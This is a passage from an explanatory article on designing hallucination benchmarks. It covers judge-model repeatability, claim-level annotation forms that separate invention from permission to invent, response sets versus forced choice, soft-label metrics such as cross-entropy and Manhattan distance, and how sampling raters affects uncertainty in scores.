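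Researchers can make a judge more repeatable by turning off random sampling, so that it always picks its most likely answer. This makes its labels look settled without making them more accurate. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries:

| Judge | One run, on average | Majority of three runs | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
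| DeepSeek-R1 version | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Taking the majority vote of three runs raised each model's score by one to three points, while a run with sampling turned off scored slightly lower than the average single run with sampling.

Judges tend to be unstable on particular items. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models choose the better of two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the choices went against the judge's most common verdict for that question. But the median across questions was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because both were almost perfectly consistent on many questions and close to guessing on a few. Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of similar quality and varied their order between trials, so ordinary comparisons may be more stable. The judges also chose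 between answers rather than labelling hallucinations.

Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reversed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. Repeating the question can't fix that, since a judge can answer consistently under each wording but differently from one wording to another.

Yagubyan estimates that it takes 11 runs, on average, for a majority vote to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. Repeated runs help make a benchmark reproducible, but a reproducible label can still be wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports that a judge can be highly stable over repeated evaluations but agree only to a limited extent with human raters. For example, a judge that flagged every Mistral answer in every run would be perfectly consistent but have a kappa of zero with the annotator.

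As with larger panels of raters, more runs can make a disputed label look more certain than it is. If a judge flags Le Goff's remark in 40% of runs, a majority of 11 independent runs will flag it only about 25% of the time. Reporting the 40% would preserve the judge's uncertainty, but it wouldn't estimate how many people object. A judge could flag the remark in every run while readers were evenly divided, or label the starling study inconsistently even though it has a definite answer.

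## Labels that separate invention from permission to invent

A yes/no hallucination label for Le Goff's remark combines at least two questions: whether the quotation is real, and whether the user allowed the model to invent it. FaithBench's "questionable" label lets raters record that they are unsure, but not what they are unsure about. If raters answer the questions separately, a benchmark can preserve their agreement about the facts and show what they disagree about.

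### A form for each claim

The procedure below is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The benchmark's builders first write down who the output is for. They then break the output into claims, keeping every "if" and "probably", and ask about each one:

1. **Scope:** Is the claim about the real world, or is it part of a story or supposition?
2. **Permission:** Did the prompt permit the model to make it up?
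3. **Truth:** Is it true in the world that applies?
4. **Reader:** Could it mislead the intended reader?

For the questions about scope, permission and the reader, each rater on a panel ticks every answer they consider reasonable. They also give an identifying number and a one-sentence reason.

Because a vote can't settle whether a claim is true, two checkers look up each claim and record whether it is true of the real world and whether it fits the prompt and the rest of the story. The panel's answer about scope then determines which result applies. Checking against the rest of the story would also catch contradictions, such as two different dates for the ban.

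Here is how a careful panel might complete the form for the clock feature and the gravity answer, with the user as the intended reader:

| Claim | Scope | Permission to invent | True in the world that applies | Could mislead the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's ban | Story | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris time | Real world | Not needed | Yes | No |
| Ten-hour day | Real world | No | No | Yes |
| Le Goff's remark | Story or real world | Yes or no | Story: yes; real world: no | Yes or no |
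| Twice the lift | Supposition | Not needed | Yes | No |
| 41% faster | Supposition | Not needed | Today's air: yes; denser air: no | Yes or no |
| Starling study | Real world | No | No | Yes |

The mayor's ban, the date of the ten-hour day and Le Goff's remark are all false in the real world, but they now have different entries on the form. The form also separates two disputes that a single label would merge. Raters might split three to two over both Le Goff's remark and the 41%, but the dispute over the 41% is about the air, not permission to invent.

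Raters' written reasons help separate mistakes from considered judgments. When raters tick two answers, the form could also ask whether the prompt was ambiguous or a label was vague, two problems that *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes. Benchmark builders would then know whether to rewrite the prompt or the guidelines. A corrected version of the text, like those in the rewriting experiment on Chinese answers, could replace the written reason.

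The annotation form has to name the intended reader because the answers depend on who that is. A user who asked for a made-up village knows that the village's mayor is invented, but visitors to a newspaper's website could easily believe the mayor is real.

Researchers have tried some of these steps separately. Raters explained their labels in *VariErr NLI*, and raters in Whiteboard judged whether invention was allowed. The question of what would mislead a reader has the least evidence behind it. Raters can only guess what would mislead someone else, so benchmark builders should check some of these guesses by showing the text to real readers.

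### Filtering out claims that nobody can check

Some automated metrics already exclude part of a text before checking it. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) has a language model extract only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details needed to identify it in the real world. The model is supposed to ignore advice, opinions and fictional stories. Two earlier metrics for long answers, FActScore and SAFE, break a text into short claims and check all of them, even a comparison between a plant pigment and a superhero's cape.

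The system reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can replace "she" with a name. It then uses each claim as a Google query, and a model reads up to ten results and decides whether they support the claim.

Three raters compared the extracted claims with SAFE's and preferred the new method in 334 of 360 judgments. The filter found 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence when GPT-4 continued passages from non-fiction books, but only 0.03 per sentence in creative stories, or about one per story, since the stories averaged 34 sentences.

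This would keep most of a story's inventions from counting as hallucinations, but an entirely invented story would still get the worst possible final score. That score combines the share of claims that the search supports with the number of supported claims, and it is zero when no claims are supported. Song and colleagues report results for stories separately from their six fact-seeking tasks. They acknowledge that the filter may still extract some uncheckable claims from fiction, but don't consider this a major concern.

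Later researchers have largely kept this definition. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes a faster version of VeriScore. *DecMetrics* (2025) uses VeriScore to decide which claims are verifiable, and warns that checking examples and hypotheticals can penalise models unfairly. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) is more useful for creative prompts. Its extraction method, Claimify, identifies text with several plausible readings that the context can't settle. The researchers also score extraction on parts of sentences, since one sentence can mix checkable and uncheckable content, as the Le Goff sentence does by putting a real historian in an invented village. In their tests, 99% of Claimify's claims followed from the source text, but a claim can follow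 from the text even if the user didn't permit it.

A filter alone would therefore handle the false quotation badly. The result depends on how it treats the clock feature:

| Filter | Claims checked | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 (25%) |
| Keep claims about real people and national history | 3 | 1 (33%) |
| Drop the whole feature as fiction | 0 | No rate |

If the filter drops the feature, the false quotation and the wrong date both disappear. If it keeps the quotation, the search finds no record of it and the claim counts as unsupported, regardless of what the user asked for. The automated system also uses the "unsupported" label both for claims that the search results contradict and for claims on which they are inconclusive, so the label gives little indication of why a claim failed. When people checked 320 claims for Song and colleagues, they found only nine of the first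 kind and 135 of the second.

Filtering out hypotheticals has a similar drawback. It would keep a benchmark from penalizing the sound inference that birds need twice the lift under doubled gravity, but it would also keep it from penalizing a model that said they need ten times the lift. A filter is useful for choosing which claims to look up, but benchmark builders still need to ask about scope and permission for each claim.

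### One forced answer or several reasonable ones

Most benchmarks use forced choice, where each rater must pick one label. With a response set, the rater ticks every label that seems reasonable. A yes/no question has three possible response sets: only yes, only no, and both. Forced choice loses information whenever a rater would have ticked both.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study how this loss affects the choice of a judge model. Guerdan and colleagues describe how raters' views turn into forced answers with the equation

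$$O = F(E\theta)$$

- **θ** is the share of raters who would give each response set if they answered carefully.
- **E** describes errors. It contains the probability that a rater who holds one response set reports another.
- **F** describes forced choice. It contains the probability of picking each label, given the response set a rater reports.
- **O** is the share of raters who pick each label when they can pick only one.

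Suppose that, on careful reflection, 20% of raters would call Le Goff's remark only a hallucination, 30% only acceptable, and 50% would consider both labels reasonable. A fifth of the raters in the last group carelessly overlook the case for "hallucination" and report only "acceptable". The rest of that group, when forced to choose, divide evenly. With the response sets in that order, and "hallucination" in the top row of the result:

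$$
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\0.6\end{pmatrix}}_{O}
=
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.5\\0&1&0.5\end{pmatrix}}_{F}
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0.2\\0&0&0.8\end{pmatrix}}_{E}
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.3\\0.5\end{pmatrix}}_{\theta}
$$

After the errors, 20% of the reported response sets contain only "hallucination", 40% contain only "acceptable", and 40% contain both. Splitting the last 40% evenly between the two labels gives 40% for "hallucination" and 60% for "acceptable".

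A population with no doubts and no errors could give the same result, if 40% accepted only "hallucination" and 60% accepted only "acceptable". Its views would be very different from those of the first population, in which 70% consider "hallucination" a reasonable label and 80% consider "acceptable" reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without errors, forced answers can't reveal the response sets unless the task has a separate option for each one, such as a clearly defined "maybe".

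This can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge. In one of their worked examples, people and two judges rate an item with labels A and B:

| | Picks A when forced | Considers A reasonable | Considers B reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Judge Z | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Judge W | 50% | 50% | 60% |

Judge Z matches people's forced answers exactly, so it ranks first in the usual comparison. But Judge W rates each label reasonable as often as people do. It ranks lower because, when both labels seem reasonable, it picks A and people pick B.

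The final study covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. According to a fuller draft, the tasks include rating the factual consistency of summaries, which is close to hallucination labelling, as well as relevance, fluency and toxicity. The researchers measured a judge's performance by whether it would block the same outputs as people and how well it estimated the share of outputs with a given property. Judges selected by standard validation with forced answers performed as much as 31% worse than those selected using response sets. The 34% figure for toxic comments came from an early version.

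The 31% is the worst case, and it depends partly on simulated human answers. The existing datasets contained only forced answers, so the researchers varied the chance that someone who picked a negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They measured this chance directly for the judge models, and on a fluency task it ranged from 10% to 53%. The loss from using forced answers grew as they assumed more people would accept both labels. On some tasks, the usual method still picked the best judge.

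Their model also assumes that all raters make errors and resolve doubts in the same way, which is doubtful given Chew and colleagues' evidence of lasting differences between raters. The case for response sets is therefore good in principle, but measuring how much they help with hallucination labels would require collecting them from people, preferably on stories.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend defining the options fully where possible and otherwise collecting response sets. If a benchmark already has forced answers, its builders can collect both forced answers and response sets on a small sample and use them to estimate F. In the draft's experiments, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as knowing F exactly. When only forced answers are available, Guerdan and colleagues suggest comparing the full distributions of human and judge answers rather than the majority labels.

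The form still needs separate questions alongside response sets, because raters can tick the same two labels for different reasons. A rater could tick both "hallucination" and "acceptable" for Le Goff's remark because the prompt is unclear, and for the starling study because a quick search found nothing. The form therefore uses response sets for the questions about scope, permission and the reader, but a checker who can't verify a study should record "unknown".

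### Preventing the dispute

Benchmark builders could avoid much of this work by stating in the prompt what the model may invent. The clock request could add "Invent the village and its residents, but keep French history accurate and don't make up quotations from real people." Le Goff's remark and the date of the ten-hour day would then both be errors. For the gravity question, adding "assume the air stays as it is" would make the 41% figure correct.

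Labeling invention separately from permission to invent should increase agreement. Detailed criteria increased agreement in the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, although their raters weren't judging fiction. Some disputes will remain because annotators can still disagree about what follows from a premise, even when the prompt states what the model may invent, as Whiteboard's prompts do.

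The added sentence also changes what the benchmark measures. People asking for a funny article rarely list which facts it must respect, and a model that obeys an explicit ban on false quotations may still invent them when the prompt doesn't mention quotations. Giving the rule only to the raters would keep the request natural, but would penalise the model for breaking a rule it was not given.

A reasonable compromise is to run each request twice, with and without the permission statement. If a model invents quotations only when the statement forbidding them is absent, it can follow the restriction but doesn't apply it by default. If it invents them in both versions, it has a more basic problem with following instructions. Raters would still need the full form for the version without the statement, but their answers on the other version would show how much of the disagreement came from leaving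 the statement out.

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses worlds with fixed rules. The benchmark has 839 questions about small grid maps, 350 about chess, and 529 about records of software tasks in a Linux terminal. Programs score the answers, so no panel has to vote. Most answers are simple, such as yes or no, a number, a location or "can't determine".

This approach suits some hypothetical questions very well. One example is what would happen in a chess game after one or two imagined moves, which a chess engine can compute. Another is which squares of a grid will still be passable after a flood spreads. There is also an explicit rule that when a signpost contradicts what the model has observed on the map, the observation takes priority.

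The results also show that disputed labels can't explain every error in hypothetical reasoning. On the grid maps, GPT-5.5 wrongly answered 0.4% of questions about what was directly visible, but 25.3% of questions about causes and future states. Extended thinking didn't always help. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on the questions about causes and future states rose from 20.1% to 25.2%.

Even without rater disagreement, a single score can hide large differences in error rate. GPT-5.5's error rate was 1.1% when the map came as a list of objects and 21.3% when it came as a combined list and drawing with earlier observations. Some of the questions differed between these formats, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

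The terminal questions are less clearly free of judgment. GPT-5.4 wrote them using records of changes to the files, then rated how clearly the context determined each answer. Liu and colleagues kept only the questions with the top rating. This probably removed many ambiguous questions, but one model's rating doesn't prove that a question has a single answer.

Benchmarks built on fully specified worlds are least useful for creative tasks. A chess position leaves nothing to invent, so a model that adds a piece to the board is wrong. Such a benchmark can test whether a model reasons correctly from a supposition, but not whether it knows which details a user would welcome. A physics simulation with a stated atmosphere could test the 41% in this way, but no equivalent program can decide whether Le Goff may appear in a joke.

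### Cost, fatigue and disagreement about permission

The form takes much more work than a single label. Five raters answering all four questions about each of the clock feature's four claims give 80 answers, compared with five if each gives the feature one label. Dividing the work reduces the total to 53. Two checkers check each claim, which makes eight checks. The claim about Paris time then needs no further questions, because a factual claim doesn't require permission to invent. The panel answers the three remaining questions about each of the other three claims, which adds 45 answers.

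That's still more than ten times the work of a single label, and a thirty-claim story would need far more. Builders could check a sample of claims, as *HalluHard* does, but a random sample of five from thirty has a one-in-six chance of including a particular false quotation. Checking every claim that names a real person, organisation or study, and sampling from the rest, would be safer. They would need to report this selection, since it would raise the apparent error rate.

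Clearer questions may save some money by reducing the number of ratings each item needs. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, judges selected using one rating per item on a task with fully defined options were as good as judges selected using three ratings per item on a task without them. This suggests that benchmark builders should improve the question before paying for more answers, though it doesn't mean that one person can represent a divided population.

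Longer forms could also tire raters and lead them to make more mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that response sets may make yes/no questions easier, because people who find both answers reasonable don't have to choose between them. They expect response sets to take more effort when there are many options, but they didn't measure either effect. Repeating a few early claims at the end of a session would help show whether raters' answers change as they get tired.

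Written explanations probably take the most time, so a large benchmark could require them only when a rater ticks two answers or the panel splits. Because raters can also agree for incompatible reasons, the builders should ask for explanations on a random sample of unanimous answers too.

The most serious objection is that raters will now disagree about permission. They probably will, but there is no good estimate of how often because Tang and colleagues didn't report agreement on Whiteboard's permission judgments. The form doesn't settle whether a comic feature may misquote a historian, but it separates that dispute from errors about whether the historian existed, so builders can apply a different policy later without relabelling everything.

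Raters who dislike the false quotation may also tick "not permitted" to justify that reaction, without thinking much about what the user asked for. To test this, builders could show some raters only the prompt and ask whether it allows invented remarks by real people, then ask other raters the same question after they have read the feature. A large difference would mean that the feature was influencing how raters read the request.

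A pilot should also compare the form with the usual single label, using randomly assigned raters and ordinary requests for stories. If new panels split over permission again while agreeing about the facts, the extra questions would be measuring a real distinction. The form would add much work but little information if the permission answers matched the old hallucination labels on nearly every claim.

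## Scores that keep disagreement visible

In the ranking example, models A and B changed places when the voting rule changed. A benchmark can avoid choosing between those rules by publishing the counts behind them:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear errors | 10% | 18% |
| Disputed outputs | 30% | 5% |
| Expected rate | 22% | 20% |
| Range | 10–40% | 18–23% |

The expected rate counts each disputed output as 0.4 of a hallucination, because 40% of raters would object to it. The bottom of the range counts none of the disputed outputs as hallucinations, and the top counts all of them.

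### What the ranges allow people to say

A's range of 10% to 40% contains B's range of 18% to 23%. A has the lower rate if disputed inventions are acceptable and the higher rate if they aren't, so the ranges don't establish an overall ranking.

They do show that A made fewer clear errors than B and produced six times as many outputs that people disagree about. B is the better choice for anyone who would reject more than 32% of the disputed outputs, the break-even point in the ranking example.

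The ranges don't include sampling error. With 100 separate outputs per model, the 95% interval for the gap in clear errors runs from about −2 to 18 points, so A's advantage could be due to chance. The gap in disputed outputs is 25 points, with an interval of about 15 to 35. The best-supported finding about these two models is that annotators disagree more about A's outputs, and a single hallucination rate would not show this.

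Two models can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges overlap. Suppose model E makes 12 clear errors and has 30 disputed outputs. Its range is 12–42%, and A's is two points lower at both ends. If readers treat the two models' disputed outputs alike, A ranks higher whichever rule they prefer. That assumption fails if A's disputes are about false quotations and E's are about invented mayors, since a reader could easily count the quotations as errors and accept the mayors. Only ranges that don't overlap would then settle the ranking.

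### Comparing a detector with a split vote

A detector needs a different kind of score, because it makes a prediction about each item. Suppose two of five raters call Le Goff's remark a hallucination. The soft label is 40% "hallucination" and 60% "acceptable", and a good detector should predict something close to that. Let $h_c$ be the share of raters who chose label *c*, and $d_c$ the detector's predicted share. Two common measures are

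$$\text{cross-entropy} = -\sum_c h_c \ln d_c \qquad \text{Manhattan distance} = \sum_c |h_c - d_c|$$

Lower is better for both. On Le Goff's remark they give:

| Predicted share for "hallucination" | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.58 | 0.76 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 78% | 1.01 | 0.76 |

Manhattan distance gives predictions of 2% and 78% the same score, since both are 38 points from the raters' 40%. Cross-entropy penalises the 2% much more, because that detector gave almost no probability to an answer that two of the five raters chose. Accuracy against the majority vote would instead score the 2% higher, because it falls on the majority's side.

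Cross-entropy can also score a perfect prediction worse than a wrong one. If raters split 60/40 on an item, a detector that predicts that split exactly scores 0.67, where lower is better. A detector that predicts 40% "hallucination" on an item every rater accepts is badly wrong, yet it scores 0.51. *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements* (2024) calls this kind of behaviour "fairly paradoxical" and finds Manhattan distance more intuitive for yes/no labels. It happens because cross-entropy can't fall below the entropy of the human votes, a measure of how divided they are. The lowest possible score therefore differs between datasets, as *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) points out. Subtracting the votes' entropy from each score fixes the problem, since a perfect prediction then scores zero on every item.

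Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, $m_c = (h_c + d_c)/2$:

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c h_c \ln\frac{h_c}{m_c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c d_c \ln\frac{d_c}{m_c}$$

It is zero for a perfect match and stays finite even if the detector gives a label zero probability. For Le Goff's remark it is 0.13 at a prediction of 2% and 0.08 at 78%, so the 78% prediction scores better, as it does under cross-entropy.

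Wasserstein distance is useful when the labels have an order. It multiplies the share of votes that would have to move by how far they would have to move. If every rater gives the starling study 5 out of 5 for how likely it is to mislead, a detector that predicts 4 and one that predicts 1 both have a Manhattan distance of 2, but their Wasserstein distances are 1 and 4. For yes/no labels, Wasserstein distance is half the Manhattan distance as defined above, so the two always rank detectors the same way.

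The choice of measure can decide which system scores best. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict how people will interpret the link between two sentences when no word such as "because" states it. With five possible labels, a model trained on the spread of votes had the best cross-entropy and Jensen–Shannon divergence, but a model trained on individual raters' labels had the best Manhattan distance, 0.367 against 0.547. With 17 labels, the model trained on the spread of votes scored best on all four measures.

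A detector can also do well on distance measures for split items by predicting 50% for everything, as the third row of the table shows. Pastor and Oostdijk therefore also check whether the model is less certain on items that divide people, and whether items it scores at 60% get about three votes in five. They found that a model trained to predict vote counts scored about the same as an ordinary one on majority labels (0.675 against 0.671, where 1 is perfect), so a leaderboard of those scores would show almost no difference between them. But the vote-trained model had a calibration error, the mismatch between predicted and actual vote shares, of 0.017, against 0.114 for the ordinary model.

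### How well systems predicted disagreement in LeWiDi-2025

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built around such measures. Its four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and natural language inference (the explained labels from *VariErr NLI*). Fifteen teams submitted predictions.

In one task, systems predicted the share of raters who chose each label. The organisers replaced cross-entropy, which they had used in earlier years, with Manhattan distance for irony and inference and Wasserstein distance for the two datasets with rating scales. In a separate task, systems predicted which label each rater chose. They were scored by error rate for irony and inference, and by average distance as a share of the scale for the rating-scale datasets.

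The table compares the best entry on each dataset with a baseline that ignores the text. When the task is to predict the share of annotators who chose each label, the baseline predicts the same typical split for every item. When the task is to predict individual annotators' labels, it predicts the most common label. Lower scores are better, and scores are comparable only within the same dataset and task.

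| Dataset | Shares: best entry | Shares: baseline | Individuals: best entry | Individuals: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrase | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Inference | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

On the irony dataset, which had 506 raters, the winning system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong and the baseline 31.6%. No other team was significantly better than the baseline, which came fifth of 11 in the overall ranking for that task. The paraphrase and inference results look much stronger, but the same four people labelled every item in those datasets and wrote reasons for their labels. The top three systems used those reasons. A written reason can reveal the label, so a detector given only the text would probably do worse.

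Systems built on language models took the top two places overall. Both showed the model examples of a rater's earlier labels and asked it to predict that rater's next label. The second-place system, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), then combined the predictions for individual raters into a predicted split. The winning team found that past labels helped a great deal and that age, gender and similar details added almost nothing.

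Without such training or examples, language models did worse. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, asked the open model Qwen3-32B to reason about how people might differ. It came fifth of 15 at predicting shares but got 41.4% of the individual irony labels wrong, clearly worse than the baseline. Averaging ten answers helped a little. Having a judge model pick the answer with the soundest reasoning did not help, although that method works well in mathematics, where one answer is right.

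None of these datasets is about hallucination, though inference is a closely related task. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show whether a system could predict how a new panel would interpret the clock feature.

### One rate for strict readers and another for lenient ones

The ends of A's range describe extreme readers who object to every disputed output or to none. Real groups are probably less uniform. Suppose three raters in seven are strict and object to 80% of disputed outputs, while the other four object to 10%. On average, 40% of raters still object to each disputed output, and the expected rates stay at 22% and 20%. But the groups would rank the models differently:

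| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict readers | 34% | 22% |
| Lenient readers | 13% | 18.5% |

No reader in this population sees a 22% rate from model A. A newsroom choosing a model could use the row for strict readers, and the developer of a bedtime story app could use the other row.

If benchmark builders form the groups in advance, for instance by age or politics, members of the same group may still disagree with each other. In *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, Pandita and Homan (2026) studied ratings of offensive comments and found that some political groups agreed among themselves much less than others.

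The alternative is to give every rater a permanent number and look for patterns in the votes. Among the five raters in Pastor and Oostdijk's study, the most frequent dissenter voted against an otherwise unanimous panel 16.5% of the time, and the least frequent 1.4%. The frequent dissenter was just as likely to dissent when the other four had split three to one. Pastor and Oostdijk take this as a sign of a stable personal standard, but careless clicking would produce the same pattern, because a careless rater's votes don't depend on how clear the item is. Written reasons would help distinguish a stable standard from carelessness.

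Luck can also create groups. If 20 identical raters each judged the same 20 disputed outputs, with a 40% chance of objecting to each one, the strictest would typically object to about 12 and the most lenient to about 4. To guard against this, builders can form the groups using half of the outputs and calculate the published rates on the other half. If the gap between the strict and lenient groups nearly disappears in the second half, the grouping was due to chance.

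Scoring a system against individual raters rather than their majority vote predates this work. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon, Zhou and colleagues asked why classifiers for toxic comments and misinformation scored so well on standard tests but were poorly received by users. Their method separates raters' stable opinions from passing mistakes and compares the classifier with those opinions. A detector that accepts Le Goff's remark matches the majority, but two in five readers would still think the detector was wrong.

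*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier built on the same principle. The developer sets the makeup of a jury, for example by giving half the seats to one group. A model trained on each rater's past labels then draws raters who fit those seats and predicts their verdicts. It repeats both steps many times to reach an outcome.

The choice of jury can determine the result. Suppose three quarters of journalists would object to Le Goff's remark, but only a quarter of novelists. On average, 50% of a jury of six journalists and six novelists would object, compared with 37.5% of a jury of three journalists and nine novelists. The jury's composition is therefore a policy choice, much like the conflict policy, and a benchmark should publish it in the same way. The jurors' verdicts are also predictions rather than votes, and the irony results from LeWiDi-2025 suggest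 that such predictions can be poor when the pool is large.

### Sampling raters as well as outputs

Most published error bars cover the choice of prompts but treat the raters as fixed. With strict and lenient readers in the population, this can make a score look far more certain than it is. If the builders choose raters at random and share the work evenly, the variance of a model's expected rate is roughly

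$$\frac{V_{\text{outputs}}}{N} + \frac{V_{\text{raters}}}{R} + \frac{V_{\text{rest}}}{L}$$

where *N* is the number of outputs, *R* the number of different raters and *L* the total number of labels. The *V* terms measure how much outputs differ, how much raters differ in strictness, and everything else. For model A and the two groups above, they come to about 0.100, 0.011 and 0.061. The standard error, a typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is then:

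| Outputs | Different raters | Labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 6.9 points |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 6.1 points |
| 100 | 30 | 300 | 3.9 points |
| 1,000 | 30 | 3,000 | 2.2 points |

Rating ten times as many outputs barely helps if the same three people rate them all. Spreading the original 300 labels over 30 people helps much more, although it requires recruiting and training 30 people.

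Builders can estimate this uncertainty from real data with a bootstrap. They draw outputs at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, then draw raters in the same way, recalculate the score, and repeat this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores gives an interval. The method works badly with three raters, because one in nine draws of raters would contain the same person three times.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* shows that ignoring who gave which label can overstate the evidence for a difference between models. In one comparison of two simulated models with 5,000 labels, the p-value (the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the models were equally good) was 0.019 when the researchers ignored raters' identities and 0.045 when they accounted for them. On a set of social media comments where the same people had rated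 whole batches, accounting for identities raised the number of labels needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

Comparing models on the same prompts also reduces the noise. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) advises against paying for repeat ratings and recommends shared prompts because a hard prompt then affects every model's score. Its proof assumes that such effects are the same size for each model. That assumption fails here because strict readers raise A's rate by 21 points compared with lenient readers, but B's by only 3.5. With three shared raters, differences in strictness alone would add a standard error of about five points to a true gap of two points.

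Whether to buy more raters per item or more items depends on the score. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated comparisons between a good model and a worse one, using the patterns of disagreement in real datasets. Pandita and Homan list the smallest budgets that reliably separated the two, with the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result:

| Dataset | Accuracy against the majority | Manhattan distance from the full split |
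|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 labels, 1 rater per item | 1,000 labels, 120 raters per item |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 labels, 1 rater per item | 500 labels, 80 raters per item |
| Offensive posts | 2,500 labels, 2 raters per item | 1,000 labels, 140 raters per item |

Korn and Welty's (2026) plain-language summary, *Building better AI benchmarks*, concludes that three to five raters are often too few, and that about 1,000 labels can be enough if builders divide them well. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* instead favoured more documents over second ratings, partly because it measured the stability of a ranking rather than the match with a range of opinions, and had only three ratings per item.

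Designers of hallucination benchmarks shouldn't copy these budgets. At 120 labels per item, a thousand labels cover about eight items, and eight stories can't represent what people ask a model to write. The simulated models also differed widely, because the researchers replaced 30% of the worse model's answer pattern with noise. In related simulations with smaller differences, Pandita and Homan found that even 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each.

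A mixed design seems more practical for creative prompts. With 3,000 labels, builders could have three people rate each of 600 outputs and add 20 more raters for 60 of them. They could use all 600 to estimate how often models make clear errors, and the 60 to see how opinion divides. They should choose the 60 at random, because three raters often agree by chance on an output that would divide a larger panel.

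Judge models add fewer independent votes than their number implies because their mistakes overlap. Kohli, in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models on inference items that 100 people had labelled and found that the panel carried about as much information as two independent votes. Benchmark builders who still want to use a judge can first test it against people. *AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a way to do this when each rater has labelled only a few items, as is common. In simulations, the test wrongly passed the worse model less than 5% of the time, but it needed more items when the labels were yes/no or each item had few raters.

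### Four objections

Soft labels from three raters are noisy. If 40% of people would object to an output, the observed share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and it will typically be off by 28 points. A majority vote rounds the same three answers to 0% or 100%, which in this example raises the average squared error from 0.08 to 0.23. Averages over many outputs are much more reliable than the share for any single output.

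The noise does affect which measure to use. With three raters and a true share of 10%, the panel will usually be unanimous, so a detector gets a better average Manhattan distance by predicting 0% than by predicting the truth. Using this measure with small panels therefore trains detectors to ignore minority judgments. Squared-error measures and cross-entropy don't have this flaw. One squared-error measure is the soft Brier score, which *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) defines as the sum of $(d_c - h_c)^2$ averaged over items.

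Small panels also make some outputs look disputed only because a rater made a mistake. Suppose each rater has a 5% chance of misjudging an output that everyone would otherwise judge alike. About 22 of A's 30 disputed outputs would show a split vote, and so would about 10 of the other 70. The total of 32 is close to the true 30, but nearly a third of those outputs aren't really disputed. When a vote splits, builders should show the raters one another's reasons, have them vote again, and call the output disputed only if they still disagree.

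Popular errors can gain credit if a benchmark puts every question to a vote, as the starling example showed. The labelling form prevents this by having checkers decide questions of fact, so the study counts as a clear error no matter how many people believed it.

Developers might also hide failures in the disputed category, especially if they run the benchmark themselves. Suppose B's developer persuaded the builders to reclassify eight clear errors as disputed. B would then have 10 clear errors, the same as A, and 13 disputed outputs. The bottom of its range would fall from 18% to 10%, but the top would stay at 23%. This would mislead readers who look only at clear errors, so the builders should always report both ends of the range together. Raters should decide what counts as disputed without knowing which model wrote the output, and the builders should publish the disputed outputs so others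 can check them.

Finally, most users do want one number. They can have one, provided that it names its reader. A newspaper might sort models by the rate for strict readers, and a games company by the rate for lenient ones. A user who fits neither group can choose a weight between 0 and 1 for disputed outputs and calculate

$$\text{rate} = \text{clear errors} + \text{weight} \times \text{disputed outputs}$$

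A benchmark that needs a default could use the expected rate for a stated population of raters and show a tie when the intervals can't separate two models. It shouldn't let an unexplained voting rule set the weight implicitly.

### A short reporting template

Ruiz and colleagues set a useful precedent in their TikTok study by reporting agreed and disputed questions separately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.667 as the dividing line. A single average would have made it hard to see that the mid-sized Qwen model was clearly worse than the largest one at recognising political posts (0.83 against 0.95), but closer to people's divided views on which posts were intolerant (a Brier score of 0.12 against 0.20, where lower is better).

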